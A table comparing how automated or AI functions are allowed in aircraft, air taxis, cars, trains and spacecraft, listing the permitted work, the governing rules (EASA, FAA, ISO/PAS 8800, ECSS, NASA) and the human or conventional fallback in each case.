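| Aircraft in Europe | Work whose failure is major at worst, with a human in charge | EASA guidance, applied to each project | A human who can override it, and a monitor with a conventional backup where risk remains |
| Aircraft in the United States | Functions the FAA accepts case by case, so far including altitude advice at level D | Existing rules and an approved issue paper | For altitude advice, a pilot who makes the decision |
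| Air taxis in Europe | The same limited work, so no catastrophic function | EASA guidance, with specific rules still to come | The pilot or conventional flight controls |
| Cars | Drive without a human where the authorities allow it | Vehicle law and permits, with ISO/PAS 8800 as guidance | A safe stop, with enough steering and braking to reach it |
| Trains | Warn the driver about obstacles; driverless use on open railways is at the research stage | Railway approval rules | The driver, with conventional signalling |
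| Uncrewed spacecraft | Sort data, and other work if the mission accepts the risk | Mission requirements, with the ECSS handbook as guidance | Usually a safe mode and help from the ground |
| Crewed spacecraft | No special ban, but the crew must survive the failure of every copy | NASA's failure tolerance rules | Different software, crew control or time to recover; otherwise a variance |
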